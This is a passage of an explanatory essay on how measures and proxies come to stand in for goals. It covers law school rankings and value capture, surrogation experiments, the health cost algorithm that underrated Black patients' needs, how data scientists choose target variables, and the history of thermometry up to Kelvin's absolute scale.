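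Much of this is Goodhart's law, since the figures improved without any improvement in the education. The people who set the rules noticed and responded. U.S. News began counting part-time students in 2009, and both the magazine and the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, later tightened the rules on reporting jobs. A job in a beauty salon no longer counts in the same way as one at a law firm, according to GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about the book. But Sauder told the interviewer that it is "a continual game," in which schools find new ways to manipulate each improved measure.

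The interviews also suggest that rankings changed how staff thought about their own schools. Even administrators who considered the formula arbitrary were proud when their school rose and ashamed when it fell, and they made ordinary decisions with the next ranking in mind. Espeland and Sauder wrote in *Rating the Rankings* (2009) that the lists had created "an authoritative, public definition of school status" and great pressure to conform to it. Even if a school was serving local people who could not easily become lawyers elsewhere, just as its founders intended, its staff would still have to explain to alumni why it had dropped ten places.

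Interviews are good evidence of what administrators felt and did, but they cannot show how much would have happened anyway. Schools competed for students before 1990, and a dean may find it convenient to blame a magazine for an unpopular decision. Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* tested part of the claim with admissions data from 1996 to 2003 and found that a school's rank affected both where applicants applied and whom schools admitted. At some schools, a fall in rank led to a weaker entering class, which lowered the next year's rank. A difference in rank that began as noise in the formula could therefore become a real difference between two schools' students.

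Business schools appear in several competing rankings that disagree with one another, while law schools had only one that mattered. *Strength in Numbers?* (Sauder and Espeland, 2006) argued that having several rankings gives any one of them less power over business schools. A business dean whose school falls in one ranking can often point to another in which it rose.

### Turning different schools into one kind of thing

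To rank a school for corporate lawyers against a school for tenants' lawyers, someone has to put both on the same scale. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), called this commensuration, the transformation of different qualities into a common metric. It discards most of what people know about each thing and keeps only differences of amount. A school with an unusual mission then looks like a lower-scoring version of its neighbours rather than a different kind of school.

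The metric also requires weights. No fact about legal education determines how many LSAT points are worth one percentage point of employment, so the magazine's staff have to choose. Readers see the resulting number and may not realise that it depends on a judgment about what law schools are for.

The historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation of why people accept such numbers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that officials often adopt strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit calculations more uniform as rival agencies and other opponents challenged its dams and canals. French state engineers, whose elite training gave them secure authority, could rely more on their own judgment. Strangers can check a calculation without knowing or trusting the person who made it. An applicant with no lawyers in the family is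 such a stranger, with little reason to believe a dean's description of the school's character.

The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how people can change when others classify them. Naming a quark does not change how it behaves, but a patient who receives a diagnosis may reinterpret old memories and act in new ways, and doctors may then have to revise their description of the condition. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality, which psychiatrists had considered very rare until diagnoses rose sharply in the 1970s and 1980s.

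The ranking has a similar loop. Schools changed their part-time programmes in response to the formula, the magazine changed the formula, and schools adjusted again. But Hacking's loop involves changes in how people understand themselves, while a dean can move students between programmes purely as a tactic. Whether the rank redefined a good school depends partly on whether people came to believe it or only acted on it.

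### The withdrawals of 2022 and 2023

Some deans did not believe the U.S. News ranking of law schools. In November 2022 Yale's law school, which had been first in every edition, announced that it would no longer supply data to the magazine. Harvard followed the same day, and more than 40 of the roughly 200 accredited schools had joined them by the following spring. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-service careers and giving aid to students who needed it. For example, the magazine had given less credit for graduates whose first public-service jobs were fellowships funded by the school.

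U.S. News continued to rank all the schools, including those that had withdrawn, using figures the ABA requires them to publish. It also changed the formula, cutting the weight of reputation from 40% to 25% and that of entering students' grades and test scores, together with the school's acceptance rate, from 21% to 10%. Employment and results on the bar exam, which graduates must generally pass to practise law, rose from about a fifth of the weight to 58%. The magazine stopped counting spending per student and now gives full credit for many fellowships that schools fund themselves.

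The effect of new weights is easy to see with two imaginary schools, each with marks out of 100.

| | School A | School B | Weight before 2023 | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 80 | 65 | 40% | 25% |
| Entering students | 85 | 70 | 21% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar examination | 70 | 90 | 21% | 58% |
| Everything else | 75 | 75 | 18% | 7% |
| Total before 2023 | 78 | 73 | | |
| Total in 2023 | 74 | 81 | | |

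Suppose a ranking changes its formula and School B overtakes School A, although neither school has changed. If "better" means "ranked higher", School B has become the better school. Someone who finds that absurd still has an idea of a good school that does not depend on the formula.

The deans' protest shows that the older idea had survived at many schools. The protest also moved the formula toward things that graduates care about, but the schools were still ranked. U.S. News had stopped ranking American dental schools in the 1990s after they refused together to cooperate, but it could keep ranking law schools without their help because the ABA already published the data.

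A factual error in a ranking is also easier to correct than a questionable definition. In 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, showed that several figures behind Columbia's second place among American universities were wrong. The university later admitted errors, and U.S. News moved it to 18th. Thaddeus could compare reported class sizes with the actual classes, but no similar check could show that reputation should count for 25% of a ranking rather than 40%.

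### How value capture works

Deans had strong incentives to act on the ranking whatever they believed. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen accepts in *Value Capture* (2024) that schools may have followed perverse incentives without changing their own values, but he is more interested in the applicants. Drawing on Espeland and Sauder's book, he reports that most applicants seemed to care about the rank directly. They assumed that the point of applying was to get into the best school, and that the list determined which school was best.

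In his account, value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich and subtle, or still forming. They enter a setting, often an institution, that presents a simplified and usually numerical version of one of those values. They adopt that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. For example, an applicant might at first vaguely want to do useful work as a lawyer. She joins a forum where everyone discusses schools by rank, and a few months later she turns down a school that suits her because another is four places higher.

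Nguyen's definition of value capture applies whether or not the person consented. People buy a step counter because they want the number to motivate them, and he counts them as captured if they end up letting the number decide what they do. His example is friends of his relatives who skipped the opera on a European holiday because it would not give them enough steps. He does not object to taking values from other people, since everyone learns values from family and friends. A friend may teach someone to love jazz, but would probably be disappointed if ten years later the pupil loved exactly the same things about it. A pupil who has come to love different things about jazz has adapted the value, which someone under value capture does not do.

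People can also use a proxy without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel healthier may aim for a daily number of steps, check after a few months whether the walking has helped, and change or drop the target if it hasn't. A student who plans to campaign for immigration reform may want a highly ranked school because its name will bring influence, yet accept a lower rank for better training in activism. Nguyen calls this controlled use, because the person can still overrule the number in favor of their fuller values.

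Capture does not always change what people say they value. A professor may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her papers by its citations and the status of the journal. Nguyen calls this application capture. It closely resembles what happened in the imaginary records office, which kept the word "fighter" while its clerks changed how they filled in the entry. A survey of the professor's values would not detect this, so an observer would have to look at which papers she calls successful and whether she ever calls a highly cited paper a failure.

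This gives a way to distinguish redefinition from a response to incentives, although Nguyen does not always apply it strictly. He explains that the law schools may only have been responding to pressure, but later lists universities that chase rankings as examples of capture. The evidence about applicants is also less decisive than he suggests. Employers care about rank, so an applicant who talks about nothing else may have a realistic view of the job market rather than captured values. Capture would be the better explanation if the applicant learned that a lower-ranked school led to the same jobs and still preferred the higher rank.

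### Why the number wins the argument

Nguyen thinks crisp measures have a competitive advantage in private thought and in public justification. In private, a score gives quick feedback and a clear sense of progress, while no fitness tracker shows how much someone enjoyed a long dinner with friends. In public, a person can use a metric to justify a decision to people who know nothing about the particular case, because institutions designed the metric to be understood without that knowledge.

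An admissions committee might be discussing an applicant with an LSAT score of 158 who has spent six years helping tenants fight eviction. One member says she would make an excellent lawyer. To agree, the others would have to read her file, trust their colleague's judgment and share some idea of what makes a lawyer excellent. Another member says admitting her will lower the median. Everyone can check that in a few seconds, and so can the university president who will ask about the ranking in April. The first argument may be better, but it takes more work to make and is harder to repeat outside the room, so Porter's point about strangers applies even within a single institution.

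Nguyen has seen something similar in university departments, where colleagues agree that they care most about students' curiosity but make daily decisions using whatever clear figures they have. He takes a larger example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, came with a long report explaining how much the index left out. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, even though no money or other concrete reward depended on it. That makes incentives a less likely explanation than in the law schools, though governments also care about their reputations, which a published rank directly affects.

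### Values that fit one life or place

Nguyen argues that people lose something when they adopt a ranking, even if they do so willingly and it motivates them. People need to adjust their values in light of experience, he says, and a standard metric interferes with this. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argued that people find out which specific goals suit them by living with a goal for a while and treating their interest or boredom as evidence of how well it fits.

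Nguyen describes doing this as a rock climber. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and most beginners try to work their way up the grades. He did too, and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant routes and climbing them with as much control as he could, and came home from trips rested and happy. Other climbers flourish by chasing grades. But someone who treats the grade as the whole value of climbing has no reason to take misery as evidence against it, and will probably conclude he needs to train harder.

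Groups can also fit their values to a place. Nguyen cites the urban writer Jane Jacobs, who noticed that people in dense cities prize privacy more than people in suburbs, because they spend so much of their lives among strangers. A law school in a poor rural state might decide that a good graduate is one who stays in the state. National metrics have to mean the same thing everywhere and be easy to add up, so their designers have to leave out most such local knowledge.

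Nguyen thinks that standard values are sometimes better. To cut carbon dioxide emissions, countries need one measure that everyone uses in the same way, and the benefit of coordination outweighs the poor local fit. He recommends "value federalism", in which people pursue some values at the largest scale and others in small groups or alone. His argument against value capture depends on the consequences of value capture, so it would be much weaker if most people who adopted a ready-made value did as well as those who adapted one. He supports it with his own experience and plausible examples, which show that a bad fit is possible but not how common it is.

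His book *The Score* (2026) starts from a puzzle the article leaves open. Scores in games give people great pleasure, while similar scores at work and school often make what they are doing less interesting. Part of the explanation is that players can stop. Someone may care intensely about points for an evening, then put the game away and choose another the next week. A student cannot set aside a grade average, because employers and universities will keep using it.

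### Managers who take the measure for the strategy

Accounting researchers have studied a similar change in controlled experiments. A company whose strategy is to please its customers may measure its success with a satisfaction survey. If its managers forget that the survey is only a rough guide, they may make decisions that raise the score but annoy customers. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this "surrogation", in which managers "act as though the measures were the construct of interest".

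In two experiments, Choi and colleagues varied how participants acting as managers earned their pay. Those paid on a single measure of a strategy were more likely to treat that measure as the strategy itself than those paid on several measures of the same strategy. The researchers explained this by attribute substitution, the idea that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. A manager who can't easily tell whether customers are pleased may look at a survey score instead.

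People paid to raise a number may do so only for the money, without mistaking the number for the goal it represents. Choi and colleagues therefore also looked at choices after removing the incentive, and at choices where favouring the measure would cost participants money. Participants still tended to favour the measure in both situations. This is much better evidence of a change in thinking than the law school interviews provide, because the incentives there never went away.

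Later experiments tested what makes the effect stronger or weaker.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012 | Pay based on one measure or several | Less surrogation with several |
| Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013 | Whether managers chose the strategy or only deliberated about it | Less surrogation only among those who chose |
| Bentley, 2019 | Whether people could explain their decisions in words | Less surrogation with explanations |
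| Akinyele, 2019 | Fixed pay or performance pay, and a controlling or flexible company culture | More surrogation with performance pay, no difference by culture |
| Wang, Chang and Cheng | Whether managers could modify their measures | Less surrogation with flexible measures |

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) had a second result that surprised the researchers. They had expected discussing the strategy to help, since discussion is a large part of choosing one. The result suggests that a company that consults its managers at length but then announces a strategy from above may gain little protection.

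Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 online workers to play managers, paying each $2.50 plus a bonus that could bring the total to $9. The experiment found an effect of performance pay, consistent with the earlier work, but did not detect an effect of culture. This is weak evidence that culture doesn't matter, because an experiment with about 40 people on each side of a comparison will often miss effects smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. The participants also only read a short description of a company's culture, which is very different from working in it for ten years.

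UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* reports that flexible measures helped most when the business environment was changing quickly. The researchers think that inviting managers to ask whether a measure still suits the strategy reminds them that the measure and the strategy are different. This is close to the regular review that makes Nguyen's step counting a controlled use. Outside the laboratory, however, managers who can rewrite their own measures may choose ones that make them look good.

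The effect does not depend on pay. *Surrogation Fundamentals* (Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams, 2021) found that people began to favour a measure simply because they had seen it, even after being told that it mattered no more to their pay than other measures. Law school applicants are in a similar position, since nobody pays them to enrol at a higher-ranked school.

In *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting* (2019), Jeremiah Bentley found experimental evidence that people paid on a measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, and then came to believe that it had more influence on the real outcome than it did. The written explanations in the experiment had a larger effect on people with a strong preference for consistency, which fits the idea that people change their beliefs to avoid the discomfort of acting against them. If the same happens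 in a law school, a dean who begins by manipulating the employment rate as a cynical tactic may end up believing that it describes the school well.

The best-known business example is the bank Wells Fargo, which wanted long relationships with its customers and measured those relationships by the number of accounts each customer held. Staff opened some 3.5 million accounts without permission. Surrogation plausibly explains why senior managers kept pushing a target that was damaging customer relationships, but it does not explain well why staff invented accounts, since they knew the customers had not asked for them.

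The experiments support the claim that people can come to treat a measure as the goal, even against their own interests. They are less informative about how long this lasts, since participants play a manager for only an hour or so. Some executives may want managers to treat measures this way. Reinking, Arnold and Sutton interviewed 27 managers and found that senior executives designed performance dashboards so that the managers below them would concentrate on the chosen measures. Those managers thought that well-designed dashboards improved their work. For someone running a warehouse, a good measure may be a better guide than a paragraph about corporate strategy, provided that someone higher up still checks whether the measure serves the strategy.

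### What applicants gained

Defenders of rankings can fairly say that the old system was less thoughtful than Nguyen makes it sound. He describes applicants who visited schools, learned about their missions and searched their souls. Many could not afford the visits, and a hierarchy of prestige existed long before U.S. News. In 1974 the sociologists Peter Blau and Rebecca Margulies published a survey in which deans named the best professional schools, including law schools. People from families of lawyers already knew the hierarchy, and a cheap magazine made some of that knowledge available to everyone else. An applicant about to borrow $150,000 has good reason to ask how a school's name will affect her chances of a job.

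This is a strong defence of publishing information about schools, but a weaker one of combining it into a rank. An applicant who wants to work in Montana needs to know how many of a school's graduates found legal jobs there, and the school's national rank may be a poor guide to that. Although the formula contains about ten measures, a reader who looks only at the rank sees one, and so loses the protection that several measures gave managers in the experiments.

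The ranking alone did not produce better information. For years, law schools could rise in it by reporting vague or flattering employment figures, because almost any job counted. The figures became more informative after graduates sued some schools and campaigners pressed the American Bar Association for clearer reports, which now separate long-term, full-time legal jobs from other work. Applicants can use those reports and decide for themselves how much each figure matters.

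People can also use a rank without adopting it as a goal, as the future immigration campaigner does. Value capture is a risk of using measures, and neither the interviews nor the experiments show that it is inevitable. But an applicant who keeps her own values is still affected by how other people use the list. If the firms she hopes to join recruit only at the top 20 schools, she may sensibly choose one of those schools, even if it teaches her less of what she wants to learn. The school will then have one more student with a high LSAT score, and its admissions office may conclude from her decision that the scholarship money was well spent.

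## Health need measured as health cost, and how data scientists choose what to predict

Law school deans knew they were adjusting their figures for a ranking, but a proxy can also fail when nobody tries to influence it. This happened with software used to select patients for extra medical care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

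The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They are expensive, so a hospital has to decide who needs them most. Need for care is the target concept, but no hospital database has an entry for it. The algorithm's makers instead used each patient's total medical costs over the following year as the label, because insurers already record them. The algorithm predicts these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, which include age, sex, diagnoses, treatments and past costs, but its makers left out race.

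### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with records of their health and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, but test results showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

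The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the money went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other possible causes, including transport, work, child care, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

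Accurate predictions of cost can produce this result. Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of care a year for a white patient and $2,000 for a Black patient, and a programme accepts anyone with predicted costs of at least $10,000. A white patient then qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. The predictions could be correct to the dollar, so a more accurate model would not help. Leaving out race does not solve the problem either, because past costs and treatments reflect who received less care.

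Cost was already a poor guide to Black patients' needs before anyone built the algorithm, so this could happen without anyone gaming the measure. Goodhart's law, by contrast, usually describes a proxy that gets worse once it becomes a target. The closest of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms is the regressional one, selection on a noisy proxy, but here the errors depended partly on race and so repeatedly affected the same group.

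### What a different label changed

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

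| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm did best on its own label, and all three were reasonably good at finding expensive and ill patients. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled when the label changed from total costs to chronic conditions.

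There was a reasonable case for predicting cost, because care management programmes exist partly to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might gain the most from them. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable costs are a better guide to possible savings than total costs. The algorithm trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total costs. A hospital that wanted only to save money would probably have lost little by predicting illness instead.

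In the study's simulation of removing the bias, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose much further, from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used the illnesses that patients actually had that year, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label alone would achieve.

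A hospital that has only cost labels may still improve its predictions of need by giving the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict future costs, using a synthetic version of the same hospital data. One used all 150 available variables, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

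This is surprising because extra information normally improves a prediction. Let *D* be the amount by which the extra information changes a model's prediction, and let *Y* be the true outcome, in this case need. If each model predicts the proxy as well as its information allows, the extra information changes the mean squared error in predicting *Y* by

E[*D*²] − 2E[*D* × *Y*].

The first term penalizes any change in the predictions. The second offsets that penalty only if the predictions tend to move in the same direction as need. Suppose two patients have the same diagnoses, but one spent more last year because she lives near a specialist clinic. Adding past costs will correctly raise her predicted spending, but it will also make her seem sicker than the other patient.

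Even a perfect measure of need would not show whether the neediest patients benefit most from the programme. Liu and colleagues describe mixed results from schemes that use data to direct help to students. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, one advising scheme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points, but a study of Wisconsin's system for flagging likely dropouts suggested little or no effect.

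### What has happened since 2019

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a future version.

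Government Technology identified the product as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. In a letter of 25 October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth had welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". Accuracy in predicting cost does not answer a criticism about need. Judged by that accuracy alone, the algorithm would have had no error to correct, but the manufacturer could still recognise the error because it had also helped to measure the excess illness.

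UnitedHealth also said that the score was only one of several things hospitals should consider, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The study measured how much difference doctors made at one hospital. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing patients at random from each band of scores would have made their share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health from each band would have made it 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, though doctors elsewhere may have done better.

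The researchers later worked with dozens of organisations and reported in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) that choosing the wrong label caused bias far more often than predicting the right one poorly. They advise organisations to list their algorithms and write down what each should ideally predict and what it actually predicts. In their example, a hospital team believes its "risk engine" predicts risk until someone reads the developer's promotional material and finds that it predicts cost. The word "risk" hides the proxy, just as saying that a heat-seeking weapon attacks armoured vehicles hides the fact that it targets heat.

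As with arrest labels, ordinary accuracy checks cannot reveal such a mismatch. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a tool that can help people compare labels. In a test on the health cost case, it needed only 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of three outcomes. The researchers had to suggest those outcomes, so someone still had to think about what the hospital wanted.

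The legal pressure to do this has weakened at the federal level. In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule ending its use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law covering federally funded programmes, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another, even if no one intended it to. The cost algorithm closely fits this description because it did not use race and the study found no intent to discriminate. New York's regulators had called its results unlawful under state law "whether intentional or not".

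### From a good customer to a credit score

The study of the hospital algorithm examined a label that had already been chosen, while Passi and Barocas's *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes a team trying to choose one. One of the two researchers spent six months working as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

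People at CarCorp disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and settled on predicting which dealer was likely to finance each person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists had too few examples to learn from.

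The team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without each person's consent, and it had approximate ranges for only about 10% of its leads. Different suppliers also used overlapping ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500. The business analysts then proposed the simpler task of predicting who had a score above 500, because market research and common wisdom in the trade suggested that those people were much more likely to get a loan.

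A good lead had become someone a dealer would finance, and then someone with a credit score above 500. Each change solved a practical problem, but the last one excluded people with lower scores whom dealers might have accepted. The model was also, at best, only slightly better than chance at predicting who scored above 500. Many people fell in the 476–525 range, on both sides of the threshold. The company halted the project two months later.

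When a business analyst explained the failure to the researchers, he talked about how hard it was to tell different kinds of bad credit apart and did not mention the original difficulty of defining a good lead. Passi and Barocas take this as evidence that changing the label had also affected how people understood the project's goal. This is only one interview, and someone asked why a model failed will naturally discuss what it was meant to predict. But his answer shows how a team can come to treat a problem with its proxy as the whole problem.

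Passi and Barocas argue that people worked out what lead quality meant while building the model, rather than measuring a quality that was already fixed. This challenges the idea of redefinition, which assumes that an earlier meaning was lost. But CarCorp's staff did start with an idea of a good lead, and though it was vague, it was clear enough to identify some mistakes. If a dealer gladly financed someone with a score of 480, everyone at the first meetings would have considered that person a good lead, even though they would have counted as a bad one under the final label.

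### Making do with the available data

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, how they chose what to predict. The interviewees usually had to start with data collected for another purpose, whereas textbooks on measurement advise researchers to define a concept and design a measure for it before collecting data. The researchers compare the interviewees' approach to bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever materials are at hand.

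The interviewees balanced five criteria:

- Validity: does the variable capture the concept they care about? This is mainly a question of construct validity.
- Simplicity: can colleagues understand the model and keep it working?
- Predictability: can a model predict the variable accurately enough?
- Portability: will the same definition work in other schools or hospitals?
- Resources: how much money, time and new data will it take?

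The data scientists were often flexible about validity, but several had fixed minimum standards for predictive accuracy. One used a cut-off of 0.7 for AUC, a common measure of the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5. When a valid variable is hard to predict, the team can see exactly how far it falls short on accuracy. Validity has no comparable single number, so a small loss of it is easier to excuse. Guerdan and colleagues found signs in several projects of what they call "standard erosion", the gradual lowering of a standard over successive revisions.

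The data scientists had five main strategies for improving a target variable. They borrowed a target variable from an earlier project, combined several outcomes, adjusted a definition, used a measure that was easier to obtain and could be checked against a better one, or swapped one outcome for another. CarCorp used this last strategy when it switched from dealers' decisions to credit scores because it lacked data on those decisions.

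One health researcher set out to predict complications of diabetes, initially using cardiovascular disease as the outcome. When the model performed poorly, the researcher switched to kidney function, which was easier to predict because it was closely related to medical measurements already in the data. But some of those measurements were so similar to the new outcome that the model's success may have revealed little about future illness. The new outcome also didn't capture the risk to a patient with healthy kidneys but a high chance of a heart attack. The researcher accepted these weaknesses because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

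### When a swap is a sound compromise

Replacing cost with chronic illness was also a swap, and it brought the hospital algorithm closer to need. A swap becomes a redefinition only when people stop judging the new variable by the original goal. The diabetes researcher could still judge the kidney measure that way and explain what it left out. But if a hospital later bought the model as a predictor of "diabetes complications" and checked it only against kidney disease, the hospital would no longer count missed heart attacks as errors. The same swap would be much safer if the model were called a kidney model.

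A good compromise also needs some evidence about the original concept, even if there is too little to train a model. An interviewee at an online mathematics platform wanted to know whether new lesson text helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team used pupils' behaviour in an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability, and could find out if the proxy was wrong by checking it against the scores it had. The interviewee did not want to measure reading ability more directly by giving pupils more tests, because these would take time away from lessons.

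Guerdan and colleagues conclude that such improvisation can produce good solutions that nobody would have planned in advance. They oppose requiring data scientists to fix the target variable before training any model, because that would prevent them from learning from the data. Instead, they suggest that teams set minimum standards for all five criteria at the start, which would let them swap variables freely while making it harder to trade away validity a little at a time. The proposal is sensible, but a minimum for validity will be harder to write than a minimum AUC of 0.7, and the interviews did not test whether the proposal works.

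The interviews are better evidence of how people make these choices than of how often the choices turn out well. The researchers found participants through their own professional networks, and the participants reported most of the successes themselves. Many of them were also experienced enough to notice problems that a beginner might miss.

One team had built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team could not tell from the tested patients whether the model would work for the rest. They looked for a way around the problem, found none, and abandoned the project.

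## Temperature: a concept its instruments improved

Replacing a judgment with a measurement can also improve the concept being measured. One example is the thermometer, which Cronbach and Meehl cited in defence of the intelligence test. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People have always judged by touch which things are hotter, but touch can give conflicting results. Someone who holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a lukewarm bowl, will feel the water as cool with the first hand and warm with the second. Around 1600, experimenters began building thermoscopes, glass tubes without a numbered scale in which air or liquid visibly expanded as it warmed. A thermoscope in the lukewarm bowl settles at one level, so its users could conclude that the difference they felt was not in the water.

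### The search for fixed points

Putting numbers on thermometers required a standard that different makers could share. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that thermometers followed "Standards kept by each particular Workman" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU course notes on Chang's book). Makers needed fixed points, which are phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. Halley suggested marking thermometers in a deep pit, where the temperature changes little between summer and winter. The 1797 Encyclopaedia Britannica reports that people soon abandoned this method as inconvenient.

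Water did not always boil at the same temperature, although its boiling point seemed a more practical fixed point. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that the Royal Society set up a committee on the problem in 1776, when the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boiled. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Experimenters eventually found that the steam above boiling water, at standard pressure, was a more reliable fixed point than the water itself.

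### Thermometers that disagreed

Two fixed points are not enough to define the temperatures between them. Thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings between 0 and 100, even if their makers mark 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling point and divide the space between evenly.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
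| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water was easy to reject because it contracts as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C, which makes a water thermometer fall when it should rise. Choosing between mercury and alcohol was harder. To read the temperature *X* from the liquid's height *Y*, an experimenter needs to know the function *f* in *X* = *f*(*Y*). The obvious way to find *f*, recording *X* and *Y* together at many points, requires a thermometer that already gives the right *X*.

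De Luc tried to get round this by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he assumed would end up exactly halfway between the two temperatures. An accurate thermometer on his 80-degree scale should then have read 40. The NYU notes give his results as 38.6 for mercury, 33.7 for alcohol and 19.2 for water, so he chose mercury. But his method assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which nobody could check without a trusted thermometer. The chemist John Dalton argued that such mixtures were really hotter than De Luc supposed, and the mineralogist René-Just Haüy argued that they were colder. Both relied on theories that treated heat as a substance, an idea physicists later gave up.

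In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault required that thermometers of one type at least agree with each other, because the same situation cannot have two temperatures. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one made of crystal read 360.5°C. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to 340°C.

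Regnault's test could rule out an instrument without any theory of heat, but it could not show that the air thermometer, which passed, was accurate. Air thermometers might all have shared an error, like the risk scores that rely on arrests. Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside his apparatus to correct for air in the thin connecting tubes, although he had found mercury unreliable at high temperatures. The tubes held so little air that even a poor reading hardly affected the result.

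### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but objected that the scale still depended on the behaviour of one gas. In his 1848 paper *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, he called it "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He proposed a scale based on the French engineer Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. In an ideal engine, the work obtained from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies it runs between. Thomson defined a degree so that a unit of heat passing down through it would yield the same work anywhere on the scale. A reading of 200°C on the air thermometer became about 180 on this scale.

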